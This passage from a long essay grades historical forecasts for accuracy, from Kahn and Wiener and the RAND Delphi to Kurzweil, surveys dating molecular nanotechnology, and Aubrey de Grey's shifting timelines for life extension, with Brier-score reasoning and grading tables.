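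In 2002, Richard Albright graded Kahn and Wiener's list with a panel of eight people from industry and universities. Each panelist independently graded every forecast from 1, for "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized", to 5, for one that left the panelist wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*).

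Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The panel's four favorites were cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. Its four least favorite were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, mining and excavation with nuclear explosives, and cheap defense against ballistic missiles.

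Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts on the list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but points to a second list in the book, of "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave those even odds, give or take a factor of five (up to 83%), so they must have thought the main list likelier than that. If they gave each of the 100 forecasts a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

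### The 1964 RAND Delphi

Kahn and Wiener picked their own forecasts. RAND, the American research organization where Kahn had worked, tried a more systematic approach. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

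Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. In one round, members gave the probability that an innovation would arrive in each of several periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave it a 50% chance of having arrived. They then reported the panel's overall opinion to its members, asked dissenters for their reasons, and invited everyone to reconsider. The experts never met, which kept persuasive speakers from dominating.

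Opinions often changed a lot between rounds. The panel's median date for widespread use of drugs to control personality moved from 2050 to 2000 after Gordon and Helmer made the question more precise. They acknowledged that the clearer wording may have brought the estimates together more than the exchange of reasons did.

Some of the forecasts are easy to compare with what happened, and others show how much depends on the wording.

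| Forecast | Year given | What happened | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, rocket-type weapon for soldiers | 1984 | The bazooka entered service in 1942 | −42 years |
| Treatment of hereditary defects by molecular engineering | 2000 | First clear success in patients in 2000, first European approval in 2012 | 0 or 12 years |
| General immunization against viral and bacterial diseases | 2000 | Not met, unless separate vaccines count | At least 26 years, or met before 1964 |
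| World population of 8 billion | 2100 | 2022 | −78 years |

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own retrospective, includes the population forecast and also credits the experts with foreseeing artificial organs and automatic translation. The weapon and vaccine forecasts come from *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), the Bryce study for Open Philanthropy. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misread both forecasts, since experts would be unlikely to predict something that already existed.

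### Mullins's larger sample

Mullins took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them government reports, and could verify 435. A forecast succeeded if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A 1990 forecast for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened from 1997 to 2003. A forecast therefore failed if the event came much too early or never came.

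By this standard, only 11 of the RAND experts' 61 forecasts succeeded, compared with 12 of Kahn and Wiener's 32. Technology forecasts overall succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 41% for demographic forecasts and 18% for economic ones. Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion only 16%. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, however, so their low success rate may reflect that one ambitious exercise more than experts in general.

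Mullins's conclusion that every method beat random guessing is weakly supported. Mullins estimated that guessing would succeed 21% of the time, but the expert forecasts succeeded only 17% of the time after a few outliers were removed. The statistical test checked only whether a method was significantly *worse* than guessing, so passing it does not show that a method was better. The 21% is probably too high, though, because it assumes that every event happens within 59 years.

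Another conclusion is that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events with a known date, which left 236 of 423 forecasts. Only 19 of these were expert forecasts, and the events they predicted arrived about six years sooner than expected on average. That average makes the experts look too cautious, but it leaves out their 39 other forecasts, including predictions of things that still hadn't happened.

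Contributors to another professional exercise, a 1969 Delphi forecast, judged it more harshly. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to these contributors, who reviewed their old predictions in hindsight. The predictions had been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Forecasts for 2025, graded halfway

In the mid-1990s the professional futurists Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines produced 107 forecasts for 2025. They considered 83 highly probable and the other 24 slightly less so. Eighteen large organizations paid for the three-year project.

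Hines graded the forecasts in 2009, with sixteen years still to run, in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* He rated 71 on track, 24 in need of "a boost", 8 coming sooner than expected and 4 already happening. More than a dozen colleagues also graded the list at his request, and they gave lower scores in eight of nine categories. Hines suggested that they would have changed their minds if he'd had time to explain his position. The lower scores and his response to them both illustrate why people should not grade their own forecasts.

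The deadline has now passed. Hines rated a global currency, the harvesting of Antarctic icebergs for fresh water, and fuel cells as a predominant source of power as on track, but none of them had happened by the end of 2025. Neither had hypersonic airliners or living mastodons, which Hines had marked as needing a boost. The list also included a prediction that AI would flourish as an aid to professionals and ordinary workers and as a check on software, which describes 2025 well. Another prediction was that there would be several trial runs at deflecting an asteroid, and NASA carried out one in 2022. These are only the predictions that are easy to grade, so they don't provide a score for the whole list.

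### Why the percentages do not make a league table

| List | Graded by | Standard for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, mainly for 2009 | Himself | Correct or "essentially correct" | 86% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | True or weakly true by 2011 | 30% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | True or weakly true in 2019 | 24% |
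| Kurzweil, Wikipedia's list | Luu | Luu's strict reading | 7% |
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | Albright's panel | Average grade of "okay" or better | 45% |
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | Mullins | Within 30% of the predicted interval | 38% |
| RAND experts | Mullins | Within 30% of the predicted interval | 18% |
| Coates and colleagues, for 2025 | Hines, a co-author, in 2009 | On track or ahead of schedule | 78% |

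Kurzweil's 42% and Kahn and Wiener's 45% don't show whether the enthusiasts' favorite or the professionals forecast better. They could have done equally well, or either side could have done much better. Kahn and Wiener were predicting 33 years ahead and Kurzweil ten. Albright's panel passed only good predictions, while Armstrong's volunteers had to give obvious ones full credit. The lists also differ in boldness, and nobody recorded what a sensible contemporary would have said about the same items.

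Scores seem to depend more on the grader than on the forecaster. The two lists that their own authors graded have the highest scores in the table, and no outside grader gave a score above 45%. In a similar case, Edward Cornish, a longtime editor of *The Futurist*, graded 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue of the magazine and found 68% of them right.

Even professionals can make mistakes when they compare such figures. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, Hines compared the 2025 list with Kurzweil's self-assessment. He treated the list's "on track" forecasts as equivalent to Kurzweil's "correct" ones, and those needing a boost as equivalent to "essentially correct". He put the remaining 12%, which were coming early or had already happened, in the same class as Kurzweil's partly correct and wrong predictions.

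None of these studies mixed Kurzweil's forecasts with the professionals' and gave them all, unnamed, to the same graders.

### Is computing easier to forecast?

Comparisons between fields are safer within a single list, because the forecasters and graders stay the same. Albright found the clearest difference, with forecasts about computing and communications doing far better than those in all other fields. The Coates forecasts show a weaker difference in the same direction. Hines judged 13 of 16 forecasts about automation and information technology to be on track or better in 2009, compared with 5 of 7 on health and 9 of 13 on the environment and resources. Hines also noticed that information technology often moved faster than forecast, and genetics more slowly. Greg Burch had seen a similar split between computing and space in the Extropians' predictions.

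Kurzweil fits this pattern poorly. Most of his predictions concern computing in some form, and most of them failed. Some of his worst misses for 2019 were about virtual reality. In 2008 commenters called speech recognition his biggest failure, and one noted that he was an acknowledged expert in that field. About a decade later, another reader thought his software predictions had held up much better than those about hardware and biology, because dictation, live captions and translation had finally become good. Armstrong's totals do not separate the fields, so these impressions remain untested.

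The record on space is also mixed. Mullins found success rates of 68% and 41% for two NASA documents from the 1970s, both above the average for technology. The first relied on measured trends, and extrapolating a trend is easier than predicting a moon base. Mullins does not show how many of these forecasts concerned spacecraft, so this is only a hint that the forecasting method matters more than the field.

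Computing predictions probably owe much of their advantage to the steady growth of computing power rather than to better forecasters. Suppose that in 1967 an application needed computers 1,000 times more powerful for the same price, which is about ten doublings. It would become feasible in 1987 if power doubled every two years, or in 1997 if it doubled every three. A forecaster who expected doubling every two years when it actually took three would still be right that the application would be feasible by 2000. Human hibernation had no similar trend to make up for a forecaster's errors about the biology.

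Vague wording adds to the advantage. A prediction of "pervasive business use of computers" comes true as long as the general trend continues, and then it stays true. Kurzweil's admirers often praise his 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to international information networks. IEEE Spectrum points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up telephone numbers and exchange messages with strangers. Kurzweil was right, but anyone who had seen the French system could have predicted much the same.

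Kurzweil's list did worst on the harder task of predicting which products people would use and by when. Falling hardware costs do the least to make such predictions come true, because cheaper chips do not make people want to talk to a computer in an open-plan office. Kurzweil's public bet that a machine will pass for human in conversation by 2029 is at least a forecast of this harder kind, with a date and a stake.

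## Surveys and panels that gave dates for nanotechnology

Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced molecular nanotechnology to the public. Drexler's molecular assembler would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions, to form chosen bonds at chosen places. Many assemblers, supplied with suitable chemicals, could make products with every atom in its intended place, including more assemblers. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the idea does not require a "universal assembler" that can make any possible object.

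The word "nanotechnology" is older than the book. *Moses of the Nanoworld* (MIT Technology Review, 1999) credits the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi with coining it in 1974 for very precise machining. According to the LessWrong post *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, Drexler's meaning was standard for about a decade. Then scientists and funders began using the word for almost any work at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre). Tim Harper, who founded a nanotechnology consultancy, recalls in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* that market forecasts lumped together semiconductors, sunscreen and textile finishes. Drexler eventually renamed the original goal "molecular manufacturing". A forecast of "nanotechnology by 2010" therefore came true in the broad sense, which included products such as sunscreen, but not in Drexler's sense, which required assemblers.

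### *Wired*'s panel of August 1995

In August 1995, *Wired* magazine published five people's forecasts of the year a molecular assembler would exist. No assembler exists as of December 2026, so we can calculate only a minimum timing error for each forecast.

| Panelist | Position in 1995 | Year given | Timing error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | Chemist, Rice University | 2000 | At least 26 years |
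| Robert Birge | Chemist, Syracuse University | 2005 | At least 21 years |
| J. Storrs Hall | Computer scientist and moderator of an online nanotechnology group | 2010 | At least 16 years |
| Eric Drexler | Chairman of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology | 2015 | At least 11 years |
| Donald Brenner | Materials scientist, North Carolina State University | 2025 | At least 1 year |
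| Average | | 2011 | At least 15 years |

Drexler, the leading advocate, named a later year than three of the other four. University scientists with no particular stake in his program gave both the earliest and the latest dates.

Drexler's answer also fits the LessWrong post's report that the 1986 book predicted assemblers within 30 years. Ventura (2026) argues in *Engines of Creation at 40* that Drexler never offered a simple countdown, and notes that Drexler and two co-authors asked in 1991 when the technology would arrive and answered, "No one knows." That was sensible, but four years later Drexler gave *Wired* a year for the technology's arrival, and he gave the Extropians dates as well.

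If Drexler and Hall count as advocates and the other three as credentialed scientists, the advocates' average is 2012.5 and the scientists' is 2010. This difference means very little, because nine of the ten ways to divide five people into a pair and a trio produce a gap of at least 2.5 years. Leaving out Smalley raises the scientists' average to 2015, which makes the advocates the more optimistic group. Even if Drexler and Hall had given the two earliest dates, the chance of that happening would have been one in ten if advocacy made no difference. A panel of five is too small to show which group was generally more optimistic, though it can show that a very early date was respectable among scientists in 1995.

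The panel was also limited to people willing to name a year, so its average could not include answers like that of the Oxford chemist Peter Atkins. Atkins reviewed a book about Drexler at around that time in *Drexler*. He expected some of the vision to come about but said he would be "greatly surprised" if it happened in the way the book described. *Nanotechnology 1996*, a newspaper-style column from May 1996 (Willett, 1996), reported predictions of 15 to 50 years, or 2011 to 2046. *Wired*'s average was at the early end of that range.

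### Smalley's change from "2000" to "never"

Smalley won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for helping to discover a new form of carbon. In November 1997 the journalist David Pescovitz asked how long it would be until nanotechnology took off, and Smalley said there was "no sensible way of telling right now" (Pescovitz, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*). Four years later Smalley wrote *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* for Scientific American. Under the headline was the question of how soon Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would appear, followed by "The simple answer is never." An editor may have written this, but it matched Smalley's position. In 2003 Smalley told Drexler in an exchange of letters that a molecular assembler of this kind "cannot be built" (Baum 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*).

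Smalley had two well-known objections. A robot's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to work in the tiny space where a reaction happens. They would also be sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off. In the 1997 interview Smalley added that a reaction depends on 10 or 20 nearby atoms, each able to move in three directions, so the robot would have to control up to 60 separate motions. Drexler replied that assemblers need no such fingers because they would position whole reactive molecules, and the bonds within each molecule would hold its atoms in place.

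Smalley might have changed his mind after 1995, or might have been thinking of a different device when *Wired* asked. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991, so he knew what Drexler meant by an assembler. In 1997 he was already raising both objections, but he still thought an assembler could work with a catalyst or enzyme at its fingertip. By 2003 he was stressing that an enzyme-like tool would need a liquid, probably water, and could make little beyond the materials of living things. Hal Finney (2001) said on the Extropians list, in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, that the "never" article contained nothing really new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

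Smalley was probably thinking of something modest in 1995, because a self-copying factory within five years would have been an extraordinary forecast for a chemist. A microscope tip that could make one chosen bond might have been enough. In 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used such a tip to carry out every step of a reaction between single molecules. If that is the kind of thing Smalley meant, his date was exactly right, though it was at least 26 years too early by Drexler's definition.

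Smalley also had a reason to sound firmer in public over time. Baum reports that Smalley thought speculation about dangerous nanorobots threatened support for the whole field. Drexler reminded Smalley of a rule Smalley had proposed, that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

### What exists in 2026

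The best evidence on the dispute comes from experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its team includes Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two longtime advocates of Drexler's program. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team attached pairs of carbon atoms to chosen places on a silicon surface, mostly by mechanical force.

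They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps a surface by measuring a tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip. In their version, molecules standing on a lower surface serve as both the tips and the tools for building on a flat silicon chip above them. The team first removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip with voltage pulses, leaving two reactive spots. Next it strips a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, which exposes a pair of carbon atoms. It then switches off the voltage and brings the two surfaces together repeatedly, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time and taking an image after each approach. Once the carbon has bonded to the silicon, the team pulls the surfaces apart, which breaks the bond between the carbon and the tool and leaves the carbon on the chip.

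This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Cowie and colleagues also added a second carbon pair on top of the first, making a chain of four atoms, and arranged nine pairs in an X. The hardest step they report, completing two such chains side by side, worked in 27 of 32 attempts.

In 2003 Smalley wrote that when molecules are pushed together, "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". In these experiments the intended reaction usually did occur, in a vacuum and without an enzyme. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, written for supporters of cryonics, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems rather than fundamental barriers. That seems fair for these few reactions, even though cryonics supporters have an obvious interest in the answer. But Smalley also predicted that the list of reactions that work reliably would be "very, very short", and so far he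 has been right. Much also depends on how the site is prepared, because carbon pairs attach to bare silicon in many different ways.

An assembler would need to be far more reliable. Building two four-atom chains side by side takes four successive transfers, and multiplying the success rates (0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84) gives about a 70% chance of getting all four right. A hundred transfers at 93% each would all succeed only about once in 1,400 tries. Correcting mistakes would help, and Biostasis describes a related experiment in which the team found and removed an unwanted silicon atom. But the carbon experiments were done at 4 degrees above absolute zero, with people checking images between approaches. Drexler's letters to Smalley describe machines that carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches bits.

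Other recent work is also some distance from an assembler. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that can move individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). The company Atomic Machines has raised $250 million, but the products described in Popa's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (2026) are micro-machines, roughly a thousand times larger than nanometre scale. Ventura, who is sympathetic to Drexler, calls the molecular factory a "long-term goal".

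Three days after the date of the paper on the carbon experiments, John Clark (2026), in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, told the Extropians' successor list that it proved the skeptics wrong. Clark had wondered for years whether AI or nanotechnology would come first, and said it had become clear about four years earlier that AI would.

### The Tel Aviv survey

By the mid-2000s, researchers were surveying much larger groups of experts, but mostly about nearer-term goals. Aharon Hauptman and Yair Sharan of Tel Aviv University asked 139 experts from 30 countries about 20 possible developments in nanobiotechnology, the use of nanoscale tools in biology and medicine. According to Nanowerk's *Survey results* (2006), the questions covered the next 25 years.

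Two contemporary reports give different dates for artificial organs and for nanomachines in the body. *The Future of Nanobiotech Predicted* (Quadraginta, 2006), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, gives 2020 and 2025 respectively. *Time estimates for nano developments 2008-2021*, by Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, gives 2018 and 2021, the median dates from respondents classed as "experts and knowledgeable". The Slashdot dates may come from a different group of respondents or from rounding.

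| Development | Date given | Position in December 2026 | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoscale agents for analysis inside cells | 2008 | Met, probably before the survey | Not meaningful |
| Nanoscale tools for manipulation inside cells | 2013 | Depends on what counts as a tool | Unclear |
| Self-repair in artificial systems | 2015 | Self-healing plastics existed by 2001 | Not meaningful |
| Biosensors that detect a single molecule | 2015 | Met by 2011 | At least 4 years early |
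| Construction of human organs | 2018 or 2020 | No full-size heart, liver or kidney grown for transplant | At least 8 or 6 years |
| Nanomachines inside the body | 2021 or 2025 | Not met, unless drug-carrying particles count | At least 5 or 1 years |

The biosensor forecast was the experts' clearest success. By 2011 Pacific Biosciences was selling a machine that read single DNA molecules in arrays of nanoscale wells. The organ forecast was too optimistic for anything as complex as a kidney, though surgeons had already implanted laboratory-grown bladder tissue. The nanomachine forecast is the least useful. In 1995, ten years before the survey, American regulators approved a cancer drug carried in nanoscale fatty bubbles, so the experts must have meant something more like a machine.

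### The IEEE Fellows survey

In February and March 2006, the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization, and the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* surveyed more than 700 Fellows of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers. The questions covered the next 50 years, according to Fierce Sensors' *Tech Experts Forecast the Next Waves of Innovation*. Pescovitz, who had interviewed Smalley, co-wrote the resulting article. On the Foresight Institute's site, Peterson listed the figures for nanotechnology, including how many answers to the timing question fell within 20 years, a period that ended in early 2026.

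| Development | Called it likely | Timing answers within 20 years | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely deployed "smart dust" sensors | 52% | 69% | Sensors are common, but not as dust |
| Commercial nanoelectromechanical systems (moving parts at nanometre scale) | 58% | 83% | Niche uses |
| Robust design tools for nanoscale fabrication | 64% | 79% | Met for computer chips |
| Viable microscale robots | 53% | 63% | Mostly experimental |
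| Nanostructured materials made to exact specifications without machining | 56% | 77% | Depends on how exact |

Peterson thought some of the answers looked too conservative and wondered whether the Fellows had assumed a limit of 20 years. If anything, the answers with dates now look a little optimistic. The Fellows were more cautious about molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure. Only 26% thought it likely that chipmakers would commonly build circuits this way, and 38.5% thought it unlikely. Chipmakers still print their circuits with light. *Turning molecules into reliable electronic devices* (Zewe, 2026) describes MIT researchers working on how to put molecular materials into devices without damaging them. But the Fellows were forecasting as far as 2056, so the question is still open.

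According to Newswise's *Bursting tech bubbles before they balloon*, the survey found that the Fellows did not expect nanotechnology to have a significant commercial impact within 20 years. They were right about the molecular manufacturing Drexler proposed but badly wrong about nanotechnology in the ordinary sense, which by 2026 included advanced computer chips and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells.

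### Did advocates and scientists disagree about dates?

Neither large survey seems to have included a question about assemblers, so the five answers in *Wired* are the closest thing to a direct comparison of dates, and they show no clear gap. People disagreed much more about whether assemblers were possible at all. MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999) reported that few chemists, physicists or materials scientists saw any evidence for them, and that many of the believers were computer scientists. The believers themselves conceded that assemblers would take decades. The doubters have been right that assemblers were not close. The Ottawa experiments make it harder to defend the claim that assemblers will never be built, but they don't support any particular date.

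Online enthusiasts were sometimes less hopeful than experts. Many Slashdot readers mocked the Tel Aviv dates, and one thought that real molecular medicine was perhaps 50 years away. Three commenters who said they worked in nanotechnology disagreed. One called the estimates "quite optimistic", and another saw progress at a "blistering pace". The third, who worked on molecular biosensors, had no trouble believing the 2015 date for detecting single molecules, and was right about this forecast, the only one in their specialty.

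The *Wired* panel was so small that changing Smalley's answer changes its median forecast. With his original answer of 2000, the median is 2010. If "never" replaces it, the median becomes 2015, which was Drexler's forecast, and a mean cannot be calculated.

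## Surveys and public predictions on life extension

Forecasts about living longer can concern at least three things. Life expectancy at birth is the average age newborns would reach if today's death rates at every age stayed the same. Maximum lifespan is the oldest age any human can reach. "Longevity escape velocity" is medical progress so fast that people's remaining life expectancy does not fall as they age.

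Life expectancy can rise without any increase in maximum lifespan. Suppose that ten of every hundred babies die at birth and the other ninety die at 80, which makes life expectancy 72. If doctors save the ten babies and they also live to 80, life expectancy rises to 80, but the oldest people still die at the same age. The longest verified life is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. Biologists still disagree about whether human lifespan has a fundamental limit, according to Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*.

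The third idea comes from Aubrey de Grey, the best-known advocate of radical life extension. In *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006), de Grey describes a hypothetical treatment that removes about half of the accumulated ageing damage from someone with 25 years left to live. The patient becomes biologically 15 to 20 years younger, then ages at about half the old rate, so it takes about 30 years to return to their original biological age. By then doctors should have better treatments that can repair some of the damage the first ones left, and the cycle repeats. The treatments don't have to be perfect, as long as they improve faster than the unrepaired damage builds up.

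In a 2005 talk, *A roadmap to end aging*, de Grey said that lifespans had been growing by one to two years per decade. Escape velocity would require gains of about ten years per decade. Someone could therefore correctly predict that life expectancy will keep rising and still be badly wrong about escape velocity.

### De Grey's dates

De Grey was a computer scientist who taught himself biology. When the surgeon Sherwin Nuland profiled him for MIT Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* (2005), he was running the computers for a genetics laboratory and publishing in scientific journals, sometimes with established gerontologists. He belongs partly to both groups compared here. His program, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), sorts the damage of ageing into seven types, including lost cells, mutations and indigestible junk, and proposes a repair for each.

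The program's first big goal is "robust mouse rejuvenation". As de Grey defined it in the 2005 talk, researchers would take mice that normally live about three years, leave them untreated until age two, and then get them to live to five on average. He thought this would probably take ten years with suitable funding. He then gave even odds of achieving the human equivalent, 30 extra healthy years for people already in middle age, within another 15 years. He gave Nuland much the same timetable and put the cost of the mouse research at about $100 million a year. He also conceded to Nuland that significant human life extension might be 100 years away.

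He has given many dates since. Some come from a Reddit question session, reported in *Highlights from Yesterday's /r/futurology AMA with Aubrey de Grey* on the pro-longevity blog Fight Aging!, and from two interviews on the same blog, *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of Human Rejuvenation* (2019) and *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years*. Others come from SENS Research Foundation's *Defeating Aging by 2036* and Lifeboat Foundation's *Aubrey de Grey — The BIG 2025 Interview* (2025). A dash in the table means the quoted answer gave no date or condition.

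| When he said it | Mouse milestone | Human milestone | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2005, to Nuland | About 2015, "very likely" before 2025 | About 2030, possibly a century away | About $100 million a year |
| July 2005, talk | Probably by 2015 | Even odds by 2030 | "Suitable funding" |
| 2005, conference paper | As early as 2015 | Even odds by about 2030 | Laboratory work well funded soon |
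| 2011, interview | – | Even odds by about 2036 | – |
| December 2017, Reddit | 2022 to 2024 | Even odds by 2037 | Better funding for mice, full funding for humans |
| April 2019, interview | – | Even odds by about 2035 | – |
| 2021, interview | – | Even odds by 2036 | – |
| March 2024, interview | – | Even odds by 2036 to 2039 | – |
| 2025, interview | 2028 | Late 2030s | Funding for the mouse study |

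De Grey's even-odds date for humans slipped by about six years between 2005 and 2011 and has barely moved since. This is a better record than that of a forecast that always stays twenty years away, because his predicted wait has shrunk from 25 years to between 12 and 15.

De Grey's predicted date for success in mice has slipped 13 years in 20, much more than his date for people. Ignoring the conditions attached to them, his 2005 forecast for mice was at least 11 years too early and his 2017 forecast at least two. In 2005 he allowed 15 years between success in mice and success in people, but his 2025 dates are about ten years apart. The human date has stayed put partly because he now expects the step from mice to people to go faster, which nobody has yet been able to test.

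Both milestones have also become easier. De Grey now leads the science at LEV Foundation, whose *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* sets a goal of at least 12 extra months in mice treated from the age of 18 months. The 2005 goal was 24 extra months in mice treated from the age of two years. The human milestone in 2005 was for the first treatments to add about 30 years, but de Grey said in 2024 that about 20 would be enough. Even supporters seem to have lost track of the change. Steve Hill's *The Best of the SENS AMA* gives the original mouse goal as doubling an old mouse's remaining life, but the goal in the 2005 talk was to triple it.

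Ray Kurzweil's predicted dates have slipped faster. The 2001 life expectancy forecast that Dan Luu criticized implied longevity escape velocity by about 2011. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that Kurzweil now says 2032, a slip of about 21 years in 25.

### What happened when someone paid for the mice

Between 2023 and 2025, the LEV Foundation tested combinations of four treatments on 1,000 mice, starting when the mice were about 19 months old. Three of the treatments were meant to repair damage: a drug to kill worn-out "senescent" cells, a gene therapy to lengthen the caps on chromosomes, and a transplant of blood-forming stem cells from young donors. The fourth was rapamycin, a drug already known to extend the lives of mice. Different groups received all four treatments, none, only one, or all but one, so that the researchers could see whether the effects added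 up or cancelled out.

De Grey said in *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* (2025), a conference talk, that the mice gained about four months. This is a third of the current target and a sixth of the 2005 one. Rapamycin or a restricted diet alone achieves about as much when started late in life, and de Grey said that the team had hoped to do better. Among females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as all four treatments together, but among males the combination did better than rapamycin for most of their lives. The oldest mice did not live radically longer than usual, and the LEV Foundation calls the study a "qualified win".

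De Grey thinks four treatments were too few. The next study would test eight on 2,000 mice. In *Progress at LEVF* (2025), LEV Foundation expected significant results in 2028 if funding continued on its course.

In Lifeboat Foundation's *How close are we to robust mouse rejuvenation* (2026), the synopsis of another de Grey talk says it is unsurprising that lifespan has not improved, even in mice, because the plan divides the problem into parts. On this view, an animal dies at the usual age until researchers have repaired nearly everything. But in the 2025 talk, de Grey was "enormously" heartened that individual treatments do add some life, since this suggests that each repair has wider benefits. Both could be true if the gains start small and grow sharply near the end. Still, the theory is hard to test before the program is finished when small gains and a lack of progress are both treated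 as encouraging.

### "Given $100 million a year"

In December 2017, de Grey defended his missed mouse date by saying that his mistake in predicting ten years "consisted entirely of overoptimism about funding" and that the science had produced no nasty surprises. Funding did fall short. Fight Aging!'s *The Indeterminate Nature of Poorly Funded Research* puts the SENS Foundation's 2010 budget at $1 million, a hundredth of what he had asked for. It argues that good and bad luck average out in a program costing $100 million a year, but that a tiny program's progress depends on a few people's choices, so nobody can sensibly predict it.

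Critics reply that the money did come. *Why the outside view suggests that longevity escape velocity is a long time away*, a LessWrong post, quotes a Reddit user who argued in 2021 that the field as a whole was getting far more than $100 million a year. MIT Technology Review (2022) supports this for the period just after, reporting that the company Altos Labs had $3 billion and that a Saudi foundation planned to spend $1 billion a year. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that de Grey had meant $100 million for SENS, which was getting about a twentieth of that.

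I think most people would agree that the commenter better interprets the plan, which named its own seven repairs and institute.

Altos and the others are mostly pursuing different ideas. But the Reddit user also overstated the error by calling the forecast at least three or four decades too optimistic. In 2021, the forecast date was six years past, and the rest of the claimed error was the user's own forecast.

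If the condition failed, the forecast is void, and de Grey gets neither blame nor credit for 2015. But listeners had to decide what to expect in the real world, where the money might or might not arrive. For that they needed a second number, the chance of the funding:

P(success) = P(funding) × P(success if funded) + P(no funding) × P(success if not funded)

Suppose that de Grey meant a 90% chance of success by 2015 with funding, and 5% without. (He mentioned 90% in the 2005 talk, for a proposed institute, but did not clearly attach it to the ten years.) If he thought the funding had a 20% chance of arriving, his overall forecast was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%, and because the mice did not appear, his Brier score is about 0.05. If he thought the funding was 80% likely, his overall forecast was 73% and his score is 0.53, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by forecasting 50%. He never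 said how likely he thought the funding was, but he later admitted to having been overoptimistic about it, so his estimate was presumably fairly high. The funding defence therefore protects his judgment of the biology only by conceding that he misjudged the funding.

A forecast can also be renewed indefinitely if it depends on a condition that is not met. Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on Progress and Timescales in Rejuvenation Research* (February 2018) still allowed ten years for the mice and another ten for the first treatments in the clinic, given funding of $100 million or more a year. Thirteen years had passed, and the ten-year countdown had not started. De Grey's Reddit forecast two months earlier is easier to grade because he said that his five to seven years assumed somewhat better funding than he had, and that he was optimistic about getting it. Including his expectations about funding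 made the forecast testable, and it proved wrong.

The 1,000-mouse study is more informative than any of this. It received the $3.5 million it cost, but the effect was smaller than de Grey had hoped. One study with four treatments cannot settle whether eight or twelve would work, but it makes it harder to blame the delay entirely on a lack of money.

### The ceilings that kept breaking

Credentialed demographers have made the opposite mistake, setting limits on life expectancy that proved too low. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), by Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, lists limits that experts had proposed and when each was passed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years, when the American figure was about 57. He had no data for New Zealand, where women had already passed his limit in 1921. Dublin and Alfred Lotka raised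 the limit to 69.93 years in 1936, and women in Iceland passed it in 1941. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that the average remaining life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 years. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

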